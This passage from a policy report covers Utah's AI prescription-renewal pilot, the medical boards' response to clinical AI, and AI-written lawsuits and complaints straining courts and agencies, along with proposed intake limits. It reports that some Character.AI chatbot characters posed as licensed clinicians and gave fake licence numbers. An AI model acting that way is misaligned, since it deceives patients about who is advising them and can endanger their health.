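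In response to an earlier draft, the Washington State Medical Association (WSMA) (2024) had raised a related concern that the commission expected doctors to understand algorithms whose details may be trade secrets. Doctors can't study training data, for example, if the company won't release it.

FSMB accepts in its report that some algorithms are too complex for anyone to follow, and says boards should not ban them outright. The doctor doesn't have to trace how the tool reached its recommendation, but she should offer a reasonable interpretation of it and explain why following or ignoring it met the standard of care. This standard works when the tool makes a recommendation the doctor can assess. But if a tool sorts a hundred scans by urgency and puts the dangerous one last, the doctor may not see it until the next day, and she has no recommendation to question.

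The report also suggests that hospitals train doctors on the tools they select, share performance reports and review the tools regularly. It recommends that developers build tools that boards can audit. These measures would help doctors a great deal, but boards can't require most hospitals or developers to adopt them.

The AMA is right to make an exception for hidden malfunctions. A doctor who reviewed the output carefully and had no warning of a fault has met the standard of care, and punishing her wouldn't make the next doctor more careful. The exception for mandated tools is weaker, because a doctor who can see that a tool is wrong should still overrule it, whoever chose it. The FSMB's text allows either approach, because the FSMB holds doctors accountable for "any harms that occur" but lets the extent depend on the tool and the risk.

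Washington's draft may also have less force than its wording suggests. In slides about its general rules, the Washington Medical Commission says it can enforce requirements only if they are in a rule. A policy statement isn't a rule, so the draft would mainly tell doctors how the commission interprets their existing duties. The commission doesn't appear to have announced an outcome.

### Utah's prescription pilot

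Boards have a harder problem when no doctor takes part in the decision. Utah has planned for this in its pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the pilot in January and called it the country's first state-approved programme to let AI legally take part in such decisions.

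The legal authority comes from Utah's legislature, not the medical board. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive particular state rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. The agency that regulates the field must also agree. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which the Medical Licensing Board advises.

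The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All three parties signed it in October 2025, though it is still titled a draft. The division promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed conduct when its AI renews prescriptions under the agreement. It also promised not to enforce the rules on professional conduct against a doctor who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and doesn't deal directly with the patient.

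In the second promise, the state gives up its usual method of regulating medicine. A licensed doctor's name is on the prescription, but the state has agreed not to discipline that doctor for it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for the named professionals as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the contract. The office's list of later changes to the contract includes none to this clause.

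Patients can still sue, and the office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure. The waiver probably matters little while a doctor reviews every renewal, because that doctor does more than lend a name, but it would matter much more if the review stopped.

### How a renewal works

Suppose a woman in rural Utah is running out of blood pressure tablets. Doctronic must first tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data, and how to complain to the state. She proves her identity through an outside service, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system matches her name, reads the drug and dose, and checks a database for more recent prescriptions. If her doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a human clinician.

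Otherwise the system asks what a doctor might ask about, including whether the tablets are working, side effects, allergies, recent illnesses, overdue lab tests, and other drugs or supplements. It then applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers her to a doctor. An approved prescription goes to her pharmacy labeled as coming from AI, and the pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic doctor. She can ask for a human doctor at any point.

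The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only a limited number of times before the patient has to see a clinician. The list of permitted drugs had 191 entries, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It also included blood thinners, which can be dangerous if a change in the patient's health is missed. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug.

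Doctors' involvement declines in three phases:

| Phase | What doctors review | Original length |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| Two | Every renewal, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients |
| Three | A monthly sample of 5–10% | Remainder of the pilot |

The state later made the first step stricter by requiring each group of drugs to reach 250 filled prescriptions before it can move to phase two. The AI office must still approve the move. Without this change, 250 successful renewals of allergy tablets could have helped to end advance review for blood thinners.

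### What the results show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the state's published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were too cautious.

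*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026), a short blog post, reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second review. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, adds that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks.

These figures are encouraging for a new system, but they mostly test how well the AI reasoned from the facts it collected, because the reviewing doctor worked from the same facts. If the AI's questions failed to reveal that a patient had been having dizzy spells, the doctor could agree with a bad renewal. Agreement also doesn't show how patients were doing months later.

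Doctronic's original contract made agreement with doctors a benchmark but set no minimum, so it is unclear what score would have been too low. The state did set minimums in a later pilot with Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of both thresholds, as would 97%, though the two pilots may measure agreement differently.

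Nobody had reported a serious safety incident about three months after launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them in later phases.

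### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and interactions and consider whether the drug still suits the patient. Without these checks, patients can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

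The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It pointed out that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. It reminded the board that its role was advisory, complained that the members had acted outside a public meeting, and invited them to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

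The state's answer is sound for phase one. But the pilot is meant to find out whether doctors can stop reviewing each renewal, and the board mainly objects to that. Consulting the board before launch would also have taken little effort.

Doctronic's best argument, from the proposal attached to its contract, is that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. For those patients, the AI's questions could be an improvement. Matt Pavelle, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. But people stop taking their medicine for many reasons besides an expired prescription, so faster renewals would prevent only some of those deaths. The company said it remained focused on "safe, evidence-based expansion of routine care access" in what appears to be its reply to the board,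 quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, also urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards. On 30 July, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations, including unions and health charities, went further. They wrote to FSMB asking it to push state boards to oppose AI renewal systems until someone had reviewed whether these were legal and safe.

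The letter warned that doctors under pressure to work quickly may simply approve whatever the AI recommends. It proposed five principles for boards:

- A licensed clinician who has considered the particular patient should be accountable for each decision.
- Boards should require records of when doctors override the AI, and not assume that they supervise it.
- Patients should know when AI is involved and how much a doctor reviews.
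- Companies should keep records good enough for an investigation.
- Boards should work with federal regulators where a system may count as a medical device.

The organisations also criticised the evidence for such systems, much of which comes from the companies or from different kinds of care. Doctronic's proposal, for example, relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by Pavelle, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly involves new problems, while the pilot renews drugs that people may take for years.

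Their argument that technology offices without medical licensing authority should defer to licensing boards is less convincing. In Utah, the division that holds this authority signed the agreement without asking the board, which had the medical expertise but not the legal power.

Relations have since improved. The board now has a working group on AI that meets regularly with the state office, which has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Utah has also gone well beyond renewals by approving a pilot in which AI diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it, with two doctors reviewing each prescription at first. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy professor on the state's advisory group, has warned that companies may be able to alter an accepted system significantly with less scrutiny than it first received.

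Doctronic's 12-month term ended in late October 2026. The company could ask for another year, but the office said it would have to decide whether to grant one. The office doesn't appear to have announced a decision.

### The federation's workgroup

Utah's approach could spread. Delaware, Kansas and Texas have also passed laws allowing supervised trials of healthcare AI, and seven more states had bills pending in June 2026, according to Sherman. A board elsewhere could find, as Utah's did, that another agency has already approved a system.

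FSMB formed its workgroup on AI partly in response to these programmes. The group will focus on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor, according to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation* (2026). It will review the 2024 policy, state trial programmes, the evidence on safety, and businesses that sell AI care directly to patients, then identify regulatory gaps and good practice on matters such as consent, record-keeping and who must supervise. Under Sherman's timetable, the group is due to report to the federation's House of Delegates, its policy-making body, in April 2027. The group doesn't seem to have published any draft recommendations.

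One question for the group is whether a state could license the AI itself. Utah's slides for its licensing board include this as a possible long-term model. The federal government would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it during a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle continuing enforcement. If the system began making dangerous mistakes, the state could suspend it everywhere at once, which it can't do by disciplining one doctor.

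Washington's commission has drafted a statement that AI cannot hold a medical licence, and the AMA agrees that this is the natural reading of the state's law. But a legislature could still create a new kind of permit for software without calling it a doctor. Utah's temporary agreements already work a little like such a permit, since they name a product, limit what it may do, and let the state withdraw permission at any time.

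### Patients who ask a chatbot

None of this covers the woman with the blood pressure tablets if she asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking them. Doctronic also offers a free health chatbot, which is anonymous by default. By the time Doctronic made its proposal to Utah, the chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats and was serving tens of thousands of people a day. The Utah agreement expressly excludes the company's other services. So no medical board checks what the chatbot tells her about her tablets, even though the state checks how Doctronic's AI renews her prescription for them.

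The reasons for letting investors consult chatbots also apply to patients, some of whom have few alternatives. Doctronic's proposal cites a report that all but five Utah counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A rule that kept patients from using chatbots would leave many of them with no advice.

As with investment advice, the case for leaving the companies alone is weaker, but their software has no licence for a board to suspend. Sherman tells boards that they have authority over the licensee, but that their statutes determine whether they also have authority over the tool. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can act against some software. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, an AI agent that adjusts patients' insulin doses within limits set by a clinician. But it has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in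 Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Chatbots that claim to be clinicians

States have a clearer basis for acting when a chatbot claims to be a doctor. Karinen's *Unlicensed Practice of Medicine* explains that Washington law forbids people without a licence from practising medicine or claiming to practise it. The ban on false claims is easier to apply, because a state can show what the chatbot said without proving that its advice amounted to medical practice.

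Utah relies on disclosure. A 2024 law requires people in regulated occupations to tell others when they are dealing with AI, and a 2025 law requires mental health chatbots to carry a disclosure that they are AI. The 2025 law also limits what these chatbots may do with personal information. The state's AI office supported both laws.

Enforcement is at an early stage. The main example is Pennsylvania's May 2026 suit against Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters. According to Sherman, the state wants to stop these characters from posing as licensed clinicians. When testers asked for proof, some characters gave fake Pennsylvania licence numbers. The suit is against the company, so the state doesn't have to treat a chatbot as a person who can break the law. There is no sign yet of a ruling.

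Even if Pennsylvania won completely, that would deal only with the false claim. A chatbot could still say truthfully that it is an AI and then tell the woman to halve her dose. To stop that, a state would probably have to show that the company was practising medicine without a licence. Karinen, who directs Washington's medical commission, warns that it can be complex to decide whether advice counts as practising medicine, even when a human gives it.

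## How far AI-written requests strain institutions, and the case for limiting intake

When a patient has a chatbot write a complaint about her doctor, someone at the medical board has to read it. Courts and securities regulators likewise have to read AI-written lawsuits and tips. Rules for staff don't apply to the people who send these, and rules for licensees don't apply to most of them. If these people account for most of the new work, such rules will do little to reduce it.

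The best figures come from the American federal courts, which record every civil case and note whether each side had a lawyer.

### Self-represented litigants in the federal courts

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from the fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For most of that time, about 11% of cases involved a self-represented litigant. The share was still 11.4% in 2023, but it rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025, an increase of 79%. A second federal database shows a similar rise at a higher level, from about 14% in 2022 to almost 20% in 2025.

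Other published figures are higher still. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* says people without lawyers bring about a third of the roughly 300,000 civil suits and 42,000 appeals that federal courts receive each year. That count presumably includes prisoners, who often sue without a lawyer.

Self-represented plaintiffs brought an average of 19,705 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. One would expect this if AI had made it easier to sue, since defendants don't choose to be in court. The growth was also concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is setting out the facts clearly, with almost none in patent or securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025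 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

Vermont had the most extreme increase, from about 45 cases a year to 1,121 in 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking a judge to make the federal immigration agency decide their applications, some of which had been pending for two years or more. One Reddit user posted a guide to suing without hiring a lawyer for the case. The user had Microsoft's Copilot draft the papers, then paid a lawyer $150 to polish them. Shah and Levy regard these as legitimate individual cases. Leaving Vermont out lowers the national share by less than half a percentage point.

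The average case also produces more activity than before. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record events such as motions, responses and judges' orders, from the first 180 days of self-represented cases. They used the 54 district courts (out of 94) with full data. By the second quarter of 2025, the total per court was 158% above its average before AI. Most of that increase came from more cases, but entries per case also rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3.

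Lawyers are adding to the load too. Early entries per case rose by 23% in cases with lawyers. Shah and Levy estimate that self-represented litigants account for 59% of the growth in filings, but these litigants account for much less of the total because about five in six of these civil cases still have no self-represented party.

So far the courts have not slowed down. The share of self-represented cases that end within 180 days is about the same as before the pandemic, and the mix of outcomes in these cases has barely changed. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before AI and 63% afterwards, and self-represented litigants still won less than 1%. The courts are handling more filings, but these records can't show whether judges and clerks are working longer hours or spending less time on each filing.

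### Who wrote the AI text

Shah and Levy also took a random sample of 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose to 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

The 18% figure covers complaints filed by lawyers as well as by people without them, so it is not the share of self-represented litigants who use AI. The sample probably included too few complaints from people without lawyers, because it came from RECAP, a public archive that depends on uploads by its users, who are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the true share across all federal complaints is higher than 18%. The test shows that AI text has become common in federal complaints, but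 it does not identify who used AI to write them.

Most American lawsuits are filed in state courts, where the evidence is newer. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that the count excludes debt collection cases. All such estimates depend heavily on how researchers set up the AI detector.

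### How the complaints fared

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found almost the same rise in self-representation with a different method. It covered about 2.8 million federal cases and counted only self-represented plaintiffs. Their share was 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% after it, and it reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. The share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before the release and by about three points a year after it.

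Cohen-Sasson then examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in the two types of case where the share had risen most. This makes the sample a better guide than Shah and Levy's to what people without lawyers are doing, although it also came from a public archive with gaps. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three traits of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted that baseline. This left 13.9% of the complaints that people had written freely after ChatGPT's release, and 4.3% of those on standard court forms.

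The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. They typically cited about a third more law for their length than unflagged ones. Among the cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Nearly 48% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of the others. Few plaintiffs in either group won, and the difference in win rates was too small to draw much from.

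Apparent first-time filers submitted 79.4% of the flagged complaints, compared with 70.2% of the rest. The study counted people as first-time filers if their names had not appeared earlier in its own sample, so the count probably includes some who had sued elsewhere. Even so, it is unlikely that a few habitual litigants with chatbots wrote most of the flagged complaints.

To explain these results, Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI is better at producing citations than at setting out the specific facts a federal complaint needs. People with weak claims may also be filing cases they would once have given up on, particularly if a chatbot agrees that they have been wronged. The study can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that a chatbot makes a good case worse.

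This is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes barely changed. Fewer than a fifth of the complaints in Cohen-Sasson's comparison were flagged, so if judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only a little over one percentage point.

### Whether AI caused the increase

Neither study shows that AI caused the rise in self-representation. ChatGPT became available to everybody at once, so there was no comparison group of courts or litigants without it. Both studies compare earlier years with later ones, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have contributed. Cohen-Sasson controlled for the district, the type of case and the pandemic, which makes some other explanations less likely. But neither study could observe who had used AI, and AI text in a complaint doesn't prove that the plaintiff wouldn't have sued without it.

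Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts suggests in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that rising consumer debt and defaults could also be bringing people to court. Tashea points out that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. The warning is fair, but that rise was much smaller than the recent one. Debt also tends to bring people into court as defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants has fallen.

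Immigration policy is another possible cause, and it may matter more from now on. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that the court's chief magistrate judge expects civil filings to double this year because of petitions from detained immigrants and AI-assisted suits.

AI is probably a large part of the explanation, because the timing and the types of case fit well, but nobody has measured how large. This uncertainty matters more for some policies than others. Restricting AI to reduce a court's workload relies on AI being the cause, while limiting the length of motions makes them shorter whatever the cause.

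### Surges outside the courts

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for similar surges across government. They define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. They count even an ordinary chatbot as an agent if it can search the web.

The researchers used AI models to search 12 countries for 13 kinds of service and fill in a record for each candidate. The models named 2,288 candidates. A service qualified for the final dataset only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to make, there was evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable outside source had publicly said that AI was involved. The lead author checked the cases by hand and kept 84, from 11 of the 12 countries. Most of the others were excluded because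 nobody had publicly linked a surge to AI.

In 58 of the 84 cases, government officials blamed AI. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims. Some letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

Requests were longer or more complicated in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with 42 cases showing both. In 87% of cases, the main cause was easily produced AI-written text, which a person still submitted by finding the right website and filling in the form. Schmitz and colleagues did not yet see AI agents navigating government websites by themselves on any scale, though they admit that officials would find this harder to notice than a strangely fluent letter. Because people still send the requests, measures that block bots would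 miss most of the current problem.

The dataset can show where to look, but not how common these surges are or how much AI contributed. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. Requiring a public statement also assumes that officials know what they are talking about, and Australia's experience with freedom-of-information requests gives some reason to doubt that. Schmitz and colleagues argue that so many officials in so many places are unlikely to be independently wrong. But the officials may not be very independent, since they have all read the same news about AI.

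Schmitz and colleagues found that the strain was mostly moderate. Some staff were overworked and some agencies asked for more money, but the researchers think a sudden operational collapse is unlikely.

### Tips and complaints to regulators

No comparable figures seem to exist for tips to securities regulators or complaints to medical boards. The flooding dataset comes closest, with 10 cases involving regulatory complaints of any kind across all its countries. A board that wants to know whether AI is increasing its workload would have to examine its own records.

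Schmitz and colleagues offer a way to estimate the risk without such figures. They think a service is most exposed when a successful request is worth money and the difficulty of applying has kept demand down until now. Tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission fit this description fairly well, because the agency pays some whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalties, and a persuasive tip takes skill to write. Complaints to a medical board fit it less well, since a patient usually gains no money from one. But many patients may never have complained because they didn't know how to put their case, which a chatbot helps them do.

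Regulators also have more freedom than courts in how they respond. A securities regulator can decide not to investigate a tip, whereas a judge has to rule on a motion even if it is nonsense. A surge of weak tips would still do harm if it caused staff to miss a good one.

### Limiting requests and leaving AI alone

Institutions can limit how much they receive and let people write it however they like. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, reports that Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal gave litigants that warning in an October ruling. A judge can limit filings without deciding whether a person or AI wrote them. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, complained about a litigant who had dumped "hundreds of pages" on the court, which would have been a nuisance even before AI.

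Limits on pages or applications are easier to enforce than rules about AI use, because a clerk can count them but can't reliably tell what software produced them. They are also fairer to careful users. A disclosure rule would apply to a tenant who used a chatbot to write two clear pages but not to a man who typed 300 bad ones himself, while a page limit would restrict only the man. Cohen-Sasson opposes barring self-represented litigants from using AI, partly because courts would struggle to enforce a ban and partly because AI may help some people obtain remedies they are entitled to.

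Schmitz and colleagues sort the possible responses into two that reduce demand and two that increase capacity:

| Response | Examples | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | Fees, caps, in-person appointments, closing online channels | Fast, with little preparation | Deters people with good claims as well as bad ones |
| Make requests less rewarding | Lower benefits, narrower eligibility, fines for failed applications | Keeps working as AI improves | Usually needs legislation and may defeat the purpose of the service |
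| Redesign the service | Structured forms, identity checks, payments without an application | Can make the service easier to use | Costs a lot at first and can take years |
| Use AI to process requests | Sorting, routine letters, simple decisions | Can handle large volumes | Faces legal limits on automated decisions and creates dependence on a provider |

Governments had explicitly responded to the surge in just over half of the 84 cases, often with nothing stronger than guidance on using AI. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked particular internet addresses from making submissions to a public consultation. The Netherlands changed the law to stop middlemen from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations, which made mass claims less profitable while still allowing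 homeowners to object. South Korea set up a service that lets people check whether a court case number is genuine.

Most of the evidence that friction affects demand predates AI, and some of it comes from cases where friction was removed. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. Schmitz and colleagues infer from such precedents that fees and limits would control most surges, but they did not measure whether any of institutions' recent responses to surges had worked.

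The right kind of limit depends on whether an institution is getting more requests or longer ones. A cap on lawsuits per person would stop someone who files 50, but it wouldn't affect the apparent first-time filers behind most of the flagged complaints or shorten a 4,000-page claim. For courts, limits on the length of filings and the number of motions in a case look more promising than limits on how many cases a person may bring.

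### Australia's proposed fees

Australia's government tried and failed to make it harder by law to request government documents. Its September 2025 bill would have charged fees for some freedom-of-information requests. The Nightly's *Labor’s blame of ‘AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs’ for FOI attack* reports that the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, and her Labor colleagues justified the changes partly by blaming these three groups. But officials questioned by senators admitted that they couldn't identify requests from AI bots or say whether there were any, according to Johnson (2025), in *No bots about it*.

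Fees were only one part of the bill. Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a chapter from the Senate committee that examined the bill, lists other disputed points, including anonymous requests, a 40-hour cap on processing and an exemption for Cabinet documents. The government wanted to widen the Cabinet exemption, which would do nothing about bots, and to ban anonymous requests. A ban might help an agency spot one person sending hundreds of requests, but it could also deter someone who suspects wrongdoing by an official they work with.

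The government dropped the bill on 5 March 2026, according to InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026). The Daily Aus' *The Govt has ditched plans to restrict FOI requests* reports that no other party supported it and that the responsible minister promised to revise and reintroduce it. Schmitz and colleagues at one point cite the bill's proposed fees as a response that appears to have been effective, but the fees never took effect.

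Fees may still be acceptable even though the bill failed. SBS News notes that every Australian state and territory except the Australian Capital Territory already charges people to lodge a request. The federal government might have had more success if it had proposed only a modest fee, or had offered better evidence about the bots. But the bill's failure does show that an institution can introduce hurdles such as fees quickly only if it already has the power to impose them.

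### The cap on medical research applications

In a notice dated 30 July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any lead researcher, starting with its September deadline (NIH, 2025). It had evidence that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. The cap covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, with exceptions for training grants and conferences. Ohio State University explains that applications from before 25 September didn't count towards the first year's limit, so the cap applied to a full calendar year only from January 2026.

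The cap affects very few people. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. A researcher who writes two or three careful proposals a year, with or without a chatbot, won't notice it. NIH can enforce the cap by counting each applicant's submissions, without investigating how anyone wrote them.

The cap will still affect some honest researchers, though. UC Davis warns that it could hurt people whose salaries depend on winning grants, especially if funders are awarding fewer and smaller ones. Such a researcher may have good reasons to apply eight times. Because the cap applies regardless of quality, it restricts someone with eight strong applications but not someone with six poor ones.

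The same notice also restricts AI use. NIH won't consider an application if AI has "substantially developed" it or any of its sections. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the researcher for a misconduct investigation and could end the grant. The cap alone would have stopped the researchers who submitted 40 applications. It is also easier to follow, because an applicant can easily tell whether she has submitted six applications but may not know how much AI help with a paragraph is too much.

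NIH does not appear to have published figures on how the policy has affected its workload. If the 1.3% were submitting only seven or eight applications each, the cap will barely reduce the total. The cap probably does more to prevent submitting 40 applications from becoming normal.

### Whom friction keeps out

The main objection to friction is that it deters the wrong people. A $50 fee means little to a company that files claims in bulk, but it could stop a tenant who has just lost her job from filing one. An in-person appointment is harder for someone who works shifts, lives far from the office or uses a wheelchair. Schmitz and colleagues warn that friction burdens poorer and less digitally skilled people most, and that it may not deter those who want to cause trouble. In courts, it can also prevent people with valid claims from ever getting a hearing.

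AI has already removed some unfair obstacles to bringing a claim. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before using AI to sue four universities for discrimination against his son. He had recently defeated part of a motion to dismiss one of the suits. If courts responded to such cases by making it harder to file, they would restore a barrier that had little to do with a claim's merit.

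Careful design can answer some of these objections to intake limits. An institution can waive fees for people who can't afford them, refund them when a request succeeds, or charge only after the first few requests. A cap can be high enough that hardly anyone reaches it, as NIH's is. Limits on length may help the people they bind. A defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse about a self-represented plaintiff who had filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI. The court struck most of them and then threw out her whole case, although the lawyer thought she would have recovered something if she had been represented. A firm page limit at the start might have helped her.

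The federal courts already charge $405 to file a case and waive the fee for people who can't pay. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards, according to Cohen-Sasson. Most recent plaintiffs therefore filed without a waiver, so the fee evidently didn't stop them. A much higher fee might, but it would fall hardest on people who earn slightly too much for a waiver.

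Doing nothing also harms people with good claims. In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy said that as the door to the courts opens wider, "maybe the queue to enter gets longer". A year's delay matters more to a worker waiting for unpaid wages than to the company that owes them. The federal courts have avoided longer delays so far, which is a good reason to begin with mild limits.

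The objection is strongest for complaints to regulators. A patient who reports a dangerous doctor is mostly protecting other patients, so a medical board that charged her a fee would discourage reports it needs. A board with too many complaints would do better to use a structured form that asks for the doctor's name, the date and what happened.

Structured forms might help courts too. Cohen-Sasson found much less evidence of AI use in complaints on court forms than in freely written ones. Part of that difference may exist because AI text is harder to detect on a form. But a form also leaves less room for long, fluent arguments, and it prompts people for the facts judges need.

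### Adding capacity

Institutions can also avoid turning people away by handling more requests. For most agencies, that means hiring staff if the budget allows. Federal courts can't hire more judges on their own, because only Congress can create judgeships, and it has added few since 1990. Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist district judges, or even creating a lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI.

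They also suggest letting judges use AI more freely. They write that current guidance prohibits federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, but the Administrative Office of the United States Courts describes its guidance as suggestions that urge caution, and at least one federal judge uses AI for first drafts of orders. The obstacle therefore seems to be caution and local policy more than a national ban. The invented quotations in the Neals and Wingate rulings are a good reason for caution.

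Using AI to sort papers is less risky than using it to decide cases. A private tool could list the claims in a long complaint with page numbers, and a clerk could check the list against the complaint much faster than writing one. But if the tool misses a valid claim on page 212, the clerk may miss it too, so an institution that uses AI this way should regularly have someone read a sample of complaints in full.

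More capacity could also attract more requests. If both sides of a lawsuit use AI to write longer papers and the judge uses AI to summarise them, everyone may end up doing more work to settle the same dispute. Shah and Levy worry about this kind of arms race, and the rise in docket entries in cases with lawyers suggests it may have begun. Limits on length would help contain it, which is a reason to combine them with extra capacity.

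Sometimes the best way to reduce requests is to fix whatever people are complaining about. The immigrants who sued in Vermont wanted the agency to decide their applications. A higher court fee would have discouraged some of them, but faster decisions would have made the lawsuits unnecessary.

### Preparing before a surge

Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to rely on friction by default, because it is often the only measure available once a surge has begun. They recommend three steps to take earlier:

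- Governments should audit their services to find the most exposed ones, looking at factors such as how much a successful request is worth and whether the law requires a full response to each.
- They should plan how to build digital identity checks into those services. This would let them enforce limits per person automatically, and fill in details they already hold so that honest applicants have less to do.
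- They should find out which responses are legal, since the law may forbid a fee, require an unstructured channel or restrict automated decisions.

The audit is the easiest to defend, because it is cheap and commits nobody to anything. Identity checks work well for grants and benefits, where the agency needs to know who is applying anyway, but are a poor fit for tips about fraud, which may depend on anonymity. They also have no effect on the length of requests, which was the more common problem in the dataset.

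The legal review matters most for courts, which have fewer options than other institutions. A federal court can adopt a local rule limiting the length of motions after public notice and comment, but it can't turn away a properly filed lawsuit because it has already received too many that year.

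## Can rules on outsiders be enforced?

Rules about AI are harder to enforce than page limits, and how much harder depends on what someone has to prove. To enforce a disclosure rule, a court must find out that a filer used AI without disclosing it. If the rule is instead a duty to cite only real cases, the court must find a fake one, whatever tool produced it. Both rules also need a penalty that filers want to avoid.

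### Detecting AI text

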